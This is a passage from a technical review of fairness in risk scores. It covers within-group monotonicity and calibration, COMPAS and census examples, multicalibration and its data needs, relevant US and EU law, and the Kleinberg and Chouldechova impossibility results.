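Two stored partitions cover all three levels, one with the single cell {1,2,3} and one with the two cells {1} and {2,3}, and the algorithm returns the finer one. Checking only neighbouring cells is enough when every group has members in every cell, because rates that never fall from one cell to the next also never fall between cells further apart.

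The running time is proportional to $n^3$ times the number of groups. With 100 levels, there are 166,650 pairs of neighbouring cells to compare in each group, which a computer can still handle easily.

Okati and colleagues also suggest allowing each group's rate to fall by up to some tolerance. They state that changing the comparison in step 2 guarantees this for every pair of scores, but that is not quite right, because small falls can add up. If a group's rates in three successive cells are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, each step is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the fall from the first cell to the third is 0.10. Anyone who uses the tolerance should check all pairs of cells in the result.

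### The census experiments

In the census experiments, a logistic regression with 16 features predicts employment and is right about 74% of the time. Okati and colleagues divided its output into $n$ levels with equal numbers of people and estimated each group's outcome rates from the 50,000 people set aside for calibration. They then drew 100 pools of 100 people from a separate half of the data, treated them as job applicants, and shortlisted enough of them to expect five who were employed. They repeated all of this 100 times for each way of defining the groups.

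They first measured how many people are exposed to misordering, meaning that someone in the same group has a higher score but a lower outcome rate. With 15 levels, more than 30% of people who were not US citizens were exposed, while almost nobody born in the US was. Over the whole population, exposure was below 5% with up to 10 levels and above 12% with 40, however they defined the groups. We would expect both patterns from the algebra above, since small groups have larger errors and finer scores are closer together.

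Some of this exposure is probably noise. Non-citizens are about 5% of the population, so with 15 levels the calibration data contain only about 170 of them per level. The difference between two estimated rates near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, while neighbouring scores are on average 6 points apart. With 40 levels, the standard error is about 9 points and the scores are only about 2 points apart. Even if non-citizens' true rates rose steadily with the score, many of the estimated rates would be out of order. Repeating the experiment 100 times would not remove this effect, because each repetition produces new reversals. The data contain almost 2,900 US-born people per level, so chance reversals are much rarer for them.

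The second question was what each repair costs. Exact calibration was usually impossible, so the comparison uses the smallest workable tolerance. Okati and colleagues show the results in full for one run with 15 levels:

| Groups defined by | Cells, finest monotone partition | Cells, pooling | Cells, calibrated up to the tolerance | Smallest tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship (4 groups) | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.10 |
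| Race (4 groups) | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Sex (2 groups) | 14 | 13 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Disability (2 groups) | 14 | 13 | 13 | 0.22 |

Merging levels to enforce monotonicity removed one of the 15 levels for the groupings by sex and disability, and more for citizenship and race. In those two groupings, the smallest group is only about 1% of the population, or roughly 33 people per level in the calibration data, so some of the merges may correct apparent reversals that are only sampling noise.

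The calibrated partitions vary much more. With groups defined by sex, the lowest level stays separate and the other 14 merge into one cell with a score of 0.48. With groups defined by race, the top 12 levels merge, so 80% of people get a score of 0.56. With groups defined by disability, the partition has 13 cells, but only because the tolerance allows a score to be off by 22 percentage points in either direction. A score with that much error is not calibrated in any useful sense, so the number of cells means little without the tolerance.

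A tolerance doesn't guarantee the right order either, and the paper reports that some of these predictors were not monotone. In the partition by sex, the two scores are 0.47 apart and the tolerance is 0.03, so by the rule above they must be in order. In the partition by race, the lowest three scores are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, which are too close together for a tolerance of 0.06 to guarantee their order.

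Shortlists depend on the scores at the top. To expect five employed people from the highest cell alone, an employer needs 5 divided by that cell's score. The scores from the same run give these lengths:

| Groups defined by | Original scores | Finest monotone partition | Pooling | Calibrated up to the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Race | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
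| Sex | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Disability | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

A list chosen at random would need 11 names, so the calibrated scores for men and women are hardly better than no scores. Monotonicity adds at most 0.3 names. Over all their runs, Okati and colleagues found that the finest monotone partition gave shorter lists than pooling or approximate calibration, and only slightly longer ones than the original scores. In the run by citizenship, though, the approximately calibrated predictor needs slightly fewer names than the monotone one. It has fewer than half as many cells, but its top cell contains two levels instead of three.

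These lists test only about the top 6% of the scale. The paper reports similar results for other list lengths, but an employer who had to choose half the applicants would be affected by merges in the middle of the scale, where the effects could differ. The comparison also disadvantages calibration, because a tolerance slightly above the minimum might have kept many of the levels in the partition by sex.

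Employment is also a poor stand-in for being qualified, as Okati and colleagues acknowledge. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced the data set, defines the label as 1 only for civilians who have a job and are currently at work, so a soldier, a retired surgeon and a teacher on sick leave all count as unqualified. The experiments show how the algorithms behave on real data with real groups, but the 30% exposure among non-citizens does not measure how often hiring software passes over the better candidates in a group.

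The theory assumes that the algorithms know the true rates, but they have only estimates. The result is monotone for the estimated rates, but the rates in a new set of people may not follow the same order. The paper notes that the method can be adapted if one can bound the estimation errors. With 33 people per level, such bounds would be very wide, so a cautious user would have to merge more levels or combine the smallest groups.

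### What a monotone score leaves open

Monotonicity constrains the order of a group's outcome rates but not how far they are from the score. In the clinical example with 50 men and 50 women, the predictor is monotone for both sexes, yet a woman with the low score is more likely to have the outcome (60%) than a man with the high score (40%). A single threshold between the two scores would select the man and reject the woman, and checking for within-group monotonicity would not reveal this problem.

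Okati and colleagues found that the groups' rates at the same score often differed considerably in the monotone predictors too. They advise caution when comparing candidates from different groups and suggest a separate threshold for each group. A user should therefore report the size of the gap at each score, as Elzayn and Goldin do, and whether the order is right.

The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list. A predictor can be monotone for women and for Black applicants but not for Black women. Okati and colleagues leave open how to achieve monotonicity for every group in some large class. Adding a group may increase the merging required but cannot reduce it.

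The guarantee, though limited, has uses beyond fairness to individual candidates. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024) study people who decide whether to apply for a job after seeing what fraction of the accepted applicants from their group turned out to be qualified. Applying makes sense if that fraction is at least the cost of the final test divided by the value of the job. In the hiring example, a stricter threshold unexpectedly lowers the fraction, since 60% of all the women are qualified but only 50% of those above the threshold are. If the test costs 0.55 of the job's value, women should apply when the employer accepts everyone for testing, but not when it accepts only those above the threshold.

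To rule this out, Horowitz and colleagues assume that people above any threshold are qualified at least as often, on average, as people exactly at it. Monotonicity within a group is sufficient for this condition to hold in that group, but not necessary. If equal numbers of people receive each of four scores, outcome rates of 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, from lowest score to highest, meet the condition even though the middle two are out of order. An employer who cares only about the average quality of each group's shortlist could accept such a reversal and keep all four scores.

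### Fairness corrections can disturb the order too

In the cases so far, the predictor misordered people before any fairness correction, but correcting for unfairness between groups can also misorder them. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, compared rankings from several popular correction methods with those from an ordinary model and found that some methods substantially reshuffled people within each group. The usual evaluations miss this because they compare only accuracy and the differences between groups.

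Reranking people within a group makes sense only if bias affects them differently. Goethals and colleagues give an example in which women are 10% less likely than equally educated men to have a high income, only because of discrimination. A model trained on such data gives every woman a score 10% too low, but it still ranks the women correctly among themselves. Lowering the threshold for women from 0.5 to 0.45 corrects the bias completely, and any reranking of the women would be a mistake. Goethals and colleagues prove that separate thresholds are enough exactly when the biased scores rank the members of each group correctly. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) concludes that a developer whose method reranks people within groups has, knowingly or not, given up the assumption that the data are free of bias that affects group members differently.

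Okati and colleagues judge whether scores are in the correct order by comparing them with recorded outcomes, while Goethals and colleagues compare them with probabilities from which all bias has been removed. If the records understate the qualifications of some women more than others, a score can be monotone for the recorded outcome and still rank women wrongly.

A predictor that cannot use group membership may have to change the order of people within a group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) considers predictors that must give every group the same distribution of scores without seeing anyone's group. It proves that, under mild assumptions, such a predictor can keep each group's members in the right order only if the best unconstrained predictor already gives every group the same distribution. Otherwise, some highly qualified members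 of the group the correction is meant to protect can be ranked below less qualified members of the same group.

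## Can group membership or better features restore calibration in each group?

The impossibility results so far concern group-blind merging, in which everyone at the same score level gets the same new score. A developer who may use group membership can calibrate the scores in every group without merging, by replacing each person's score with their own group's outcome rate at that level, so a member of group $z$ at level $i$ gets $r_{i,z}$ instead of $a_i$.

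The new predictor is calibrated within groups by construction. Each group member with a new score of 0.4 had an old score at which 40% of that group's members have the outcome, so 40% of the members with that new score have it. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor is calibrated in every group if its score is the outcome rate given the group and any summary of a person's features, such as an old score. The summary itself can be uncalibrated or a poor predictor of the outcome.

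For the two COMPAS ratings, this gives four scores in place of two.

| Rating | Same score for everyone | Score for women | Score for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.2% | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| High | 61.4% | 51.3% | 63.5% |

The gap that no merge could close disappears because women and men no longer share a score. Accuracy also improves. At a level where one group has share $s$ and the rates differ by $g$, the mean squared error falls by $s(1-s)g^2$. For all 7,214 defendants, it falls from 0.2250 to 0.2233. This reduction is small, about 7.5% of the reduction from using the two ratings instead of giving everyone 45.1%.

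The new scores inherit any fault in the outcome data, including the error that Barenstein found and any bias in who gets charged.

### Ranks between groups can change

Giving each group its own scores can reverse two people's ranks, which merging neighbouring levels never does. On the ten-point COMPAS scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower, so a woman with a 6 would probably move below a man with a 5.

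In the clinical example with 50 men and 50 women, the new scores are 0.1 and 0.4 for men and 0.6 and 0.9 for women, so every woman now ranks above every man. If a clinic can treat 50 people, the original scores select 10 men and 40 women, of whom 40 have the outcome. The new scores select all 50 women, of whom 42 have it. The clinic reaches two more people who need treatment, but it treats none of the eight men who have the outcome.

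Within a group, ranks change only where the original score ordered people incorrectly. In the hiring example, women who had scored 0.7 now get 0.625 and women who had scored 0.8 now get 0.5, which correctly reverses their order.

### Small groups give noisy rates

Splitting a level by group leaves fewer people for estimating each rate. For the 591 women with a high COMPAS rating, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, small compared with the 10-point error that the new score removes. With ten scores, there would be about 140 women per score, and the standard error would be about 4 points.

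A simple calculation shows when the split is worth making. Suppose the shared score is off by $e$ for some group, and a developer estimates the group's rate $r$ from $n$ members. The estimate has an expected squared error of $r(1-r)/n$, so it beats the shared score on average only if

$$n > \frac{r(1-r)}{e^2}$$

About 25 women with a high rating would have been enough. An error of two percentage points at a rate near 50% takes more than 600 people.

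The developer can also take a weighted average of the shared score and the group's observed rate. If $e$ is the typical size of the shared score's errors for groups, the best weight on the observed rate is $e^2/(e^2 + r(1-r)/n)$, which is one half at the break-even point and approaches 1 as the group grows. This applies the reasoning behind Kelley's formula to a group's rate instead of a person's ability. However, the smallest groups, which often have the largest errors, stay closest to the shared score.

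### Thresholds set by group

Instead of recalibrating the scores within each group, a decision-maker can keep them and give each group its own threshold. If each group's outcome rate rises with the score, setting each threshold where that group's rate crosses 50% selects the same people as recalibrating and accepting everyone above 50%.

In Corbett-Davies and Goel's pretrial example, the risk threshold above which detaining someone makes sense is the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the threshold is 50%. They argue that a rule that accounted for the two-point difference between women's and men's COMPAS scores could detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same benefit to public safety. They also mention anecdotal reports that some judges already mentally discount women's scores.

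*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for a variety of fairness constraints, the best rule for overlapping groups needs only one parameter per group rather than a separate threshold for every combination of groups. With ten overlapping groups, that means setting ten parameters instead of up to 1,024 thresholds.

Even when scores are calibrated in each group, a common risk threshold can divide a scarce resource very unevenly. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies predictors that have more information about some groups than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a base rate of 10%, and a clinic has 50 appointments. Group 1 has good medical records, so 50 of its members have a score of 0.9 and the rest have about 0.06. Group 2's records are so poor that everyone in it has a score of 0.1. Both groups' scores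 are calibrated, but a common threshold that fills the 50 appointments gives them all to Group 1.

| Rule | Places for group 1 | Places for group 2 | Expected number with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Equal chance of a place for people with the outcome | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| Largest product of the groups' successes | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The second rule, equal opportunity, gives most places to the group the clinic knows least about. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the resulting loss in successful allocations can grow without limit, while the loss under their version of the third rule, proportional fairness, is bounded. All three rules use the same calibrated scores, so calibration does not determine which one the clinic should adopt. Better records for group 2 would make the trade-off between the rules less severe.

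### What the law allows

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to within-group norming, in which public employment offices reported how an applicant ranked among applicants of the same race. Norming raised the reported scores of Black and Hispanic applicants. The Act also forbids recalibration by group, which would often lower those scores because, as Kelley's formula shows, a noisy test overstates the ability of the lower-scoring group at every score.

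Elsewhere the answer depends on who is deciding and which attribute they use. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that US constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race or sex as suspect, and courts examine them closely. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk score used at sentencing to include gender because it promoted accuracy. But Loomis had argued that using gender violated due process, so the court didn't decide whether it violated equal protection. The ruling doesn't support using race, and it doesn't bind courts in other states. Starr (2023) treats the ban on statistical discrimination (using group membership as a predictor) as a principle of US law. Starr's cases include criminal risk assessment and the race-adjusted test norms in the National Football League's concussion settlement.

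In the European Union, data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which can be an obstacle to adjusting scores by group. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The permission therefore suits an audit or a one-off correction better than a score that requires each new applicant's ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems, so anyone who relies on it should check the text in force. Sex does not count as sensitive data under these rules, but EU equality law still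 limits its use in decisions.

### Better features

A developer who can't use group membership may be able to add the feature it was a proxy for. In the earlier example of job applicants with the same test result, that feature was experience in the trade. A score that uses experience is 60% for applicants who have it and 20% for those who don't, and both numbers are right in both groups. Adding experience removes the gap and makes the score finer, whereas merging makes it coarser.

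A new feature can also create a gap. In the four-level example, merging levels 1 and 2 gave a score of 0.25 that was correct for both groups. A feature that separates those two levels again makes the predictor more accurate, but it brings back a gap of five percentage points at each of them. So developers need to recheck calibration within groups whenever they improve a model.

Liu and colleagues show that such gaps must nevertheless become small as the score approaches the best possible one. They compare a score $f$ with the outcome rate given everything known about a person, including their group:

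$$f^B(x,z) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, Z=z)$$

Here $X$ stands for the features and $Z$ for the group. Let $L(f)$ be the score's mean squared error and $L^*$ the error of $f^B$. Their proof gives

$$E\,\bigl|\,f - P(Y=1 \mid f, Z)\,\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{L(f) - L^*}$$

The left side is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate in their group at that score. The argument has three steps:

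1. No score based on the features and the group beats $f^B$, and the excess loss $L(f) - L^*$ equals the mean squared distance between $f$ and $f^B$.
2. Among the members of one group with one score, the calibration error is the average of $f - f^B$. Positive and negative distances can cancel in that average, so the mean squared calibration error is no larger than the mean squared distance.
3. The average size of an error never exceeds the square root of its mean square.

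If the two COMPAS ratings are the only features, $f^B$ consists of the four scores in the table above. The excess loss is then 0.0017, which gives a bound of 4.1 percentage points. The average error is 3.2 points, so the bound is fairly tight here. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a larger constant, for logistic loss, which many models are trained to minimise.

Because of the square root, guaranteeing a small gap requires a much smaller excess loss. An excess loss of 0.0025 guarantees an average gap of at most 5 points, and lowering that limit to 1 point requires an excess loss of 0.0001. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which no learning method can do better than a gap proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples. In those cases, reducing the gap to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

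### Why the gap can persist

The comparison with $f^B$ is demanding because $f^B$ uses group membership even when the score may not. Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts, and with two groups the split is

$$L(f) - L^* = \text{sampling error} + \text{model error} + E\bigl[s(X)\,(1-s(X))\,g(X)^2\bigr]$$

Sampling error comes from having too little data, and model error comes from using a type of model that is too simple. In the last term, $s(X)$ is one group's share of the people with features $X$, and $g(X)$ is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among those people. More data and a richer model can reduce the other two terms to zero but don't change the last one. If women reoffend less often than men with identical recorded features, a group-blind score will stay wrong for both groups.

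The last term vanishes if $g(X)$ is zero, which means that group membership no longer matters once the features are known. Adding experience to the hiring score achieves this. The term also vanishes if $s(X)$ is always 0 or 1, which means that the features determine each person's group. The model can then learn separate rates for the groups without a column labelled "sex" or "race". The calibration is the same in both cases, but in the second the developer has in effect used group membership, which might matter to a court or an applicant.

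Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*, trained logistic regressions to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the Adult data set, which has 14 features for 48,842 people, training on 80% of the data and testing on the rest. Calibration error by sex and by race fell along with the loss as they added training examples or features. Removing group membership from the features made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range.

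But the Adult data also record whether a person is a husband or a wife, so removing the sex column hides little. Overlapping confidence intervals are also weak evidence, since a small group has wide intervals whether or not its scores are calibrated. The experiments support the theorem's prediction that calibration error falls with loss, but they are of little help with a case like COMPAS, in which the score didn't use sex and its features apparently didn't make up for the omission.

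### Calibration by sex and by race can fail for their combinations

A score that is calibrated for each sex and for each race may still have large errors for combinations of the two. Suppose 400 people have a score of 0.5, with 100 in each combination of sex and race. The table gives the outcome rate for each combination.

| | Race A | Race B | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
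| Men | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Both sexes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rate is 0.5 for women and for men, and also for each race, so the score passes an audit by sex and an audit by race. Yet it is off by 10 percentage points for all 400 people. Because the four subgroups are of equal size, passing both audits requires any two subgroups that share a sex or a race to have equal and opposite errors, but those errors could be much larger. If the subgroup rates were 1, 0, 0 and 1, the score would be off by 50 points for everyone and still pass both audits.

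Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, gives a similar example with seven people and connects it to the case *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later round of layoffs by seniority. Five Black women sued. The court would hear a claim of race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964.

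Conversely, Stewart shows that a score calibrated for every combination of sex and race is also calibrated for each sex and each race, because the rate in a larger group is an average of the rates in its parts. It therefore makes sense to replace each score with the outcome rate among people in the same combination who received it. In the table above, the new scores would be 0.6 and 0.4.

### Rival groupings

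Stewart also shows that sometimes a score can be calibrated for several groupings at once only if it is perfect, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. One of his examples has three people: a Black man and a Black woman who have the outcome, and a white man who doesn't. The woman is the only woman, so calibration by sex requires her score to be 1. The white man is the only white person, so calibration by race requires his score to be 0. The Black man can't also get a 0, because then half the men with that score would have the outcome. With any other score he would be the only man who has it, so calibration by sex requires his score to be 1.

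That example depends partly on extreme base rates, but Stewart's next one does not. It groups six people in three ways, by sex, race and sexual orientation, and every group includes people with the outcome and people without it.

| Person | Sex | Race | Orientation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | B | Gay | Yes |
| 2 | Man | L | Straight | Yes |
| 3 | Man | W | Straight | No |
| 4 | Woman | B | Straight | No |
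| 5 | Woman | L | Gay | No |
| 6 | Woman | W | Straight | Yes |

Each race has two members, one with the outcome, so calibration by race means each pair gets either the correct scores of 1 and 0 or 0.5 for both. The same is true of the two gay people, persons 1 and 5, so the pairs for races B and L must both be correct or both be tied at 0.5. If they are tied, the men with a score of 0.5 are persons 1 and 2, who both have the outcome, and possibly person 3, who does not. Their outcome rate is then 1 or 2/3. If only the pair for W is tied, the only man with a score of 0.5 is person 3, and the rate is 0. Calibration among men requires a rate of 0.5, so no pair can be tied and the score must be perfect.

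Stewart concludes that even two or three groupings can rule out calibrated scores in all but trivial cases. His own result about combinations implies that this impossibility is narrow, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. If each person's score is the outcome rate in their combination of groups, the scores are always calibrated for every grouping. They are also imperfect if even one combination contains both people with the outcome and people without it. So the impossibility can arise only when everyone in each combination has the same outcome. In the two examples, this happens because no combination has more than one member. In a county with thousands of defendants, nearly all combinations of sex, race and age band will include people with and without the outcome.

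The practical difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and with ten score levels there are 10,240 rates to estimate. A data set of 100,000 people averages about ten people per rate, and a rate based on ten people can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

### How multicalibration works

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to protect many overlapping groups without estimating a rate for every combination. Its criterion, multicalibration, requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group on a long list. The list might include every group that four attributes can describe, such as women over 40 with a degree who rent their home. Every group must make up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population. Within each group, the outcome rate at each score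 must be within $\alpha$ of that score, except for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's members.

The algorithm corrects one error at a time:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from an existing predictor.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands.
3. For each group and each band, find the group's members whose scores are in that band. Skip them if there are too few.
4. Compare their average score with their outcome rate. If the two differ by too much, add the difference to the score of each of these people.
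5. Go through the whole list again, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.
6. Give everyone in a band the band's average score.

Repeated passes are necessary because groups overlap, so a correction for women may disturb the scores of people over 40. But the process always ends. If a correction shifts the scores of $m$ people by $\delta$, the sum of the squared distances between their scores and their true probabilities falls by $m\delta^2$. That sum starts finite and can't go below zero, so only a limited number of large corrections are possible.

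Suppose the list contains only women, men, race A and race B, and the four combinations are equally large. The table follows one pass.

| | Women, race A | Women, race B | Men, race A | Men, race B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Starting score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the corrections by sex | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the corrections by race | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

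All four combinations end up with the right score, although none of them is on the list. Once the scores of women and men differ, checking race A separately at 0.7 and at 0.5 amounts to checking women and men of race A separately. But with the diagonal rates of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 is calibrated in every group on the same list, so the algorithm stops without making any corrections. It can find the error only if at least one of the combinations is on the list.

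*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes an implementation of the algorithm that saves each correction in a list and applies the list, in order, to the scores of new people. The program must be able to determine from a new person's features which groups they belong to, so it can't calibrate a score for a group that the data don't identify. If any of the groups are defined by race or sex, the corrections use race or sex, and the legal limits apply. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues see an advantage in their method not singling out sensitive groups for special treatment. That holds only if the groups are defined without sensitive attributes, or if sensitive attributes are just some of the many used to define them.

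Unlike merging, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected score's mean squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the original's by less than $6\alpha$, and that large corrections improve accuracy. But *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that multicalibration makes the predictor more complex.

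### How much data multicalibration needs

The algorithm chooses each correction in light of earlier ones, so if it keeps consulting the same data, it may end up correcting noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit what it can learn from the data. The algorithm submits its current average score for a set of people and receives a noisy estimate of the true rate only if its guess is far enough off. Otherwise it hears only that the guess is close enough. With this safeguard, the number of examples it needs is of the order of

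$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the data required. Halving the tolerance takes about 45 times as much data, and halving the size of the smallest group takes nearly three times as much. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups unless the list of groups has a structure that a learning algorithm can exploit.

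Later methods need much less data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ on average error, about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are necessary and sufficient when the number of groups can grow as the tolerance shrinks. Ordinary calibration and multicalibration for a fixed number of groups both take about $1/\varepsilon^2$. With a growing number of groups, halving the tolerance therefore takes about eight times as much data, instead of four. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that the methods that reach the $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate don't work by simple repeated correction, and that the usual correction methods need about $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples.

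These newer results use a definition of error that can hide large errors in small groups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon weight a group's errors by its share of the whole population. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its scores are all off by 50 percentage points, its error is only 0.005. Multicalibration with an error of 0.01 therefore guarantees nothing for that group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) weights errors in the same way. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure error relative to the size of the group, which is why their data requirement depends on $\gamma$. Comparing two guarantees therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

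### When does it improve on ordinary training?

Developers usually apply multicalibration as a correction to a finished model, and the correction needs data that the model has not seen. A developer with a fixed data set therefore has to hold some of it back from training. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether this is worthwhile in about 40,000 experiments on eight data sets, with models ranging from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. To make the comparison fair, they trained the uncorrected models on the held-back examples as well.

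Models that were well calibrated overall without correction tended to be fairly well calibrated in the groups too. The correction was more useful for models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon add that, on some tasks, ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a group-by-group correction. Isotonic regression fits a single rising curve to everyone's scores.

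This fits the theorem of Liu and colleagues, since a model close to the best possible score can't have large gaps on average in any sizeable group. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* reaches a related conclusion for networks that minimise loss well enough. But developers can't learn from its proof which groups a particular network protects, as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note. They analyse a different approach, in which each round trains a new model with the previous model's score as an extra feature. The method sorts scores into bands only once, at the end, so developers can choose the width of the bands after training.

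Meta uses a method of this kind on a large scale. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly trains decision trees and has corrected the scores of hundreds of the company's models. Developers name the features that matter, and the system searches for the groups automatically. Live tests compared it with Platt scaling, which adjusts everyone's scores with a single curve, and it did significantly better on 24 of 27 models. These tests don't show how it compares with training the original models on more data. The amount of data may explain why these results are more favourable than those of Hansen and colleagues. A company that makes over a million predictions a second can easily set aside some examples for a correction, but a hospital with a few thousand patients may do better to train on all of them and then check the groups it is most worried about.

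## How does this impossibility compare with the known impossibility theorems for fairness criteria?

Merging can fail to calibrate a score within groups even when calibration is the only requirement. The best-known impossibility theorems about fairness concern a different problem, which is achieving both calibration within groups and equal errors across them. They grew out of the dispute over COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues recount two findings about the tool that can both be true: critics found that its errors fell unevenly on Black and white defendants, and later analyses found that its risk estimates were about equally well calibrated for both groups.

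### Calibration conflicts with balance

Kleinberg and colleagues add two conditions to calibration within groups. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't have it. They prove that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

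The proof is short. Take a group with base rate $b$, and let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the average scores of its members without and with the outcome. Under calibration within groups, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

$$(1-b)\,m_0 + b\,m_1 = b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m_1 = 1 - \frac{1-b}{b}\,m_0$$

This is a line through $m_0 = 0$, $m_1 = 1$, and its slope depends only on the base rate. Balance for both classes puts the two groups at the same point, which must lie on both lines. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at $m_0 = 0$, $m_1 = 1$. Scores can't go below 0 or above 1, so everyone without the outcome must have a score of 0 and everyone with it must have a score of 1. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and there is no conflict.

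For example, suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and people without the outcome have an average score of 0.2 in both groups. People with the outcome then average 0.8 in the first group and 0.53 in the second.

*Beyond Incompatibility* points out that the proof only needs each group's average score to equal its base rate, even if the scores are not calibrated at each value. A proof by Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, also covers average scores that miss the base rate by the same amount in both groups, as they would if a court overstated everyone's risk by five points. If balance holds, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves $m_1 - m_0 = 1$, which again means perfect prediction.

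Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions hold approximately, then the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. The two lines show how large the imbalance has to be (the calculation is not in their paper). Write $b'$, $m_0'$ and $m_1'$ for the second group. Subtracting its equation from the first group's and rearranging gives

$$(1-b')(m_0 - m_0') + b'(m_1 - m_1') = (b - b')\,\bigl(1 - (m_1 - m_0)\bigr)$$

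The left side is a weighted average of the two imbalances. The right side is the difference in base rates, reduced according to how well the score separates people with the outcome from people without it.

COMPAS does a poor job of separating people with a new charge from people without one. When women and men get their own calibrated scores for the two ratings, as in the previous section, men with a new charge average 52.2% and men without one 42.9%, only 9.3 points lower. The base rates of men and women differ by 11.6 points, so the average imbalance must be 11.6 × (1 − 0.093) = 10.5 points. Women with a new charge average 40.7% and women without one 32.9%, which is 11.5 and 10.0 points below men with the same outcome. If the score separated men with and without a new charge by 50 points, the average imbalance would fall to 5.8 points.

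### Yes-or-no ratings

Courts often act on a rating such as "high risk" and ignore the finer score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for such ratings. It involves three quantities for each group:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the fraction of people with a high rating who have the outcome.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of people without the outcome who have a high rating.
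- The false negative rate (FNR) is the fraction of people with the outcome who have a low rating.

In a group with base rate $b$, people who have the outcome and a high rating make up $b(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of the group. People who have a high rating without the outcome make up $(1-b)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. The ratio of the second number to the first must be $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$, and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's formula:

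$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The COMPAS figures for women fit the formula for the false positive rate. Women have a base rate of 35.7%, a predictive value of 51.3% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, so the formula's three factors are 0.555, 0.950 and 0.608. Their product is 0.321, which matches the false positive rate of 32.1% that Downey gives from the counts.

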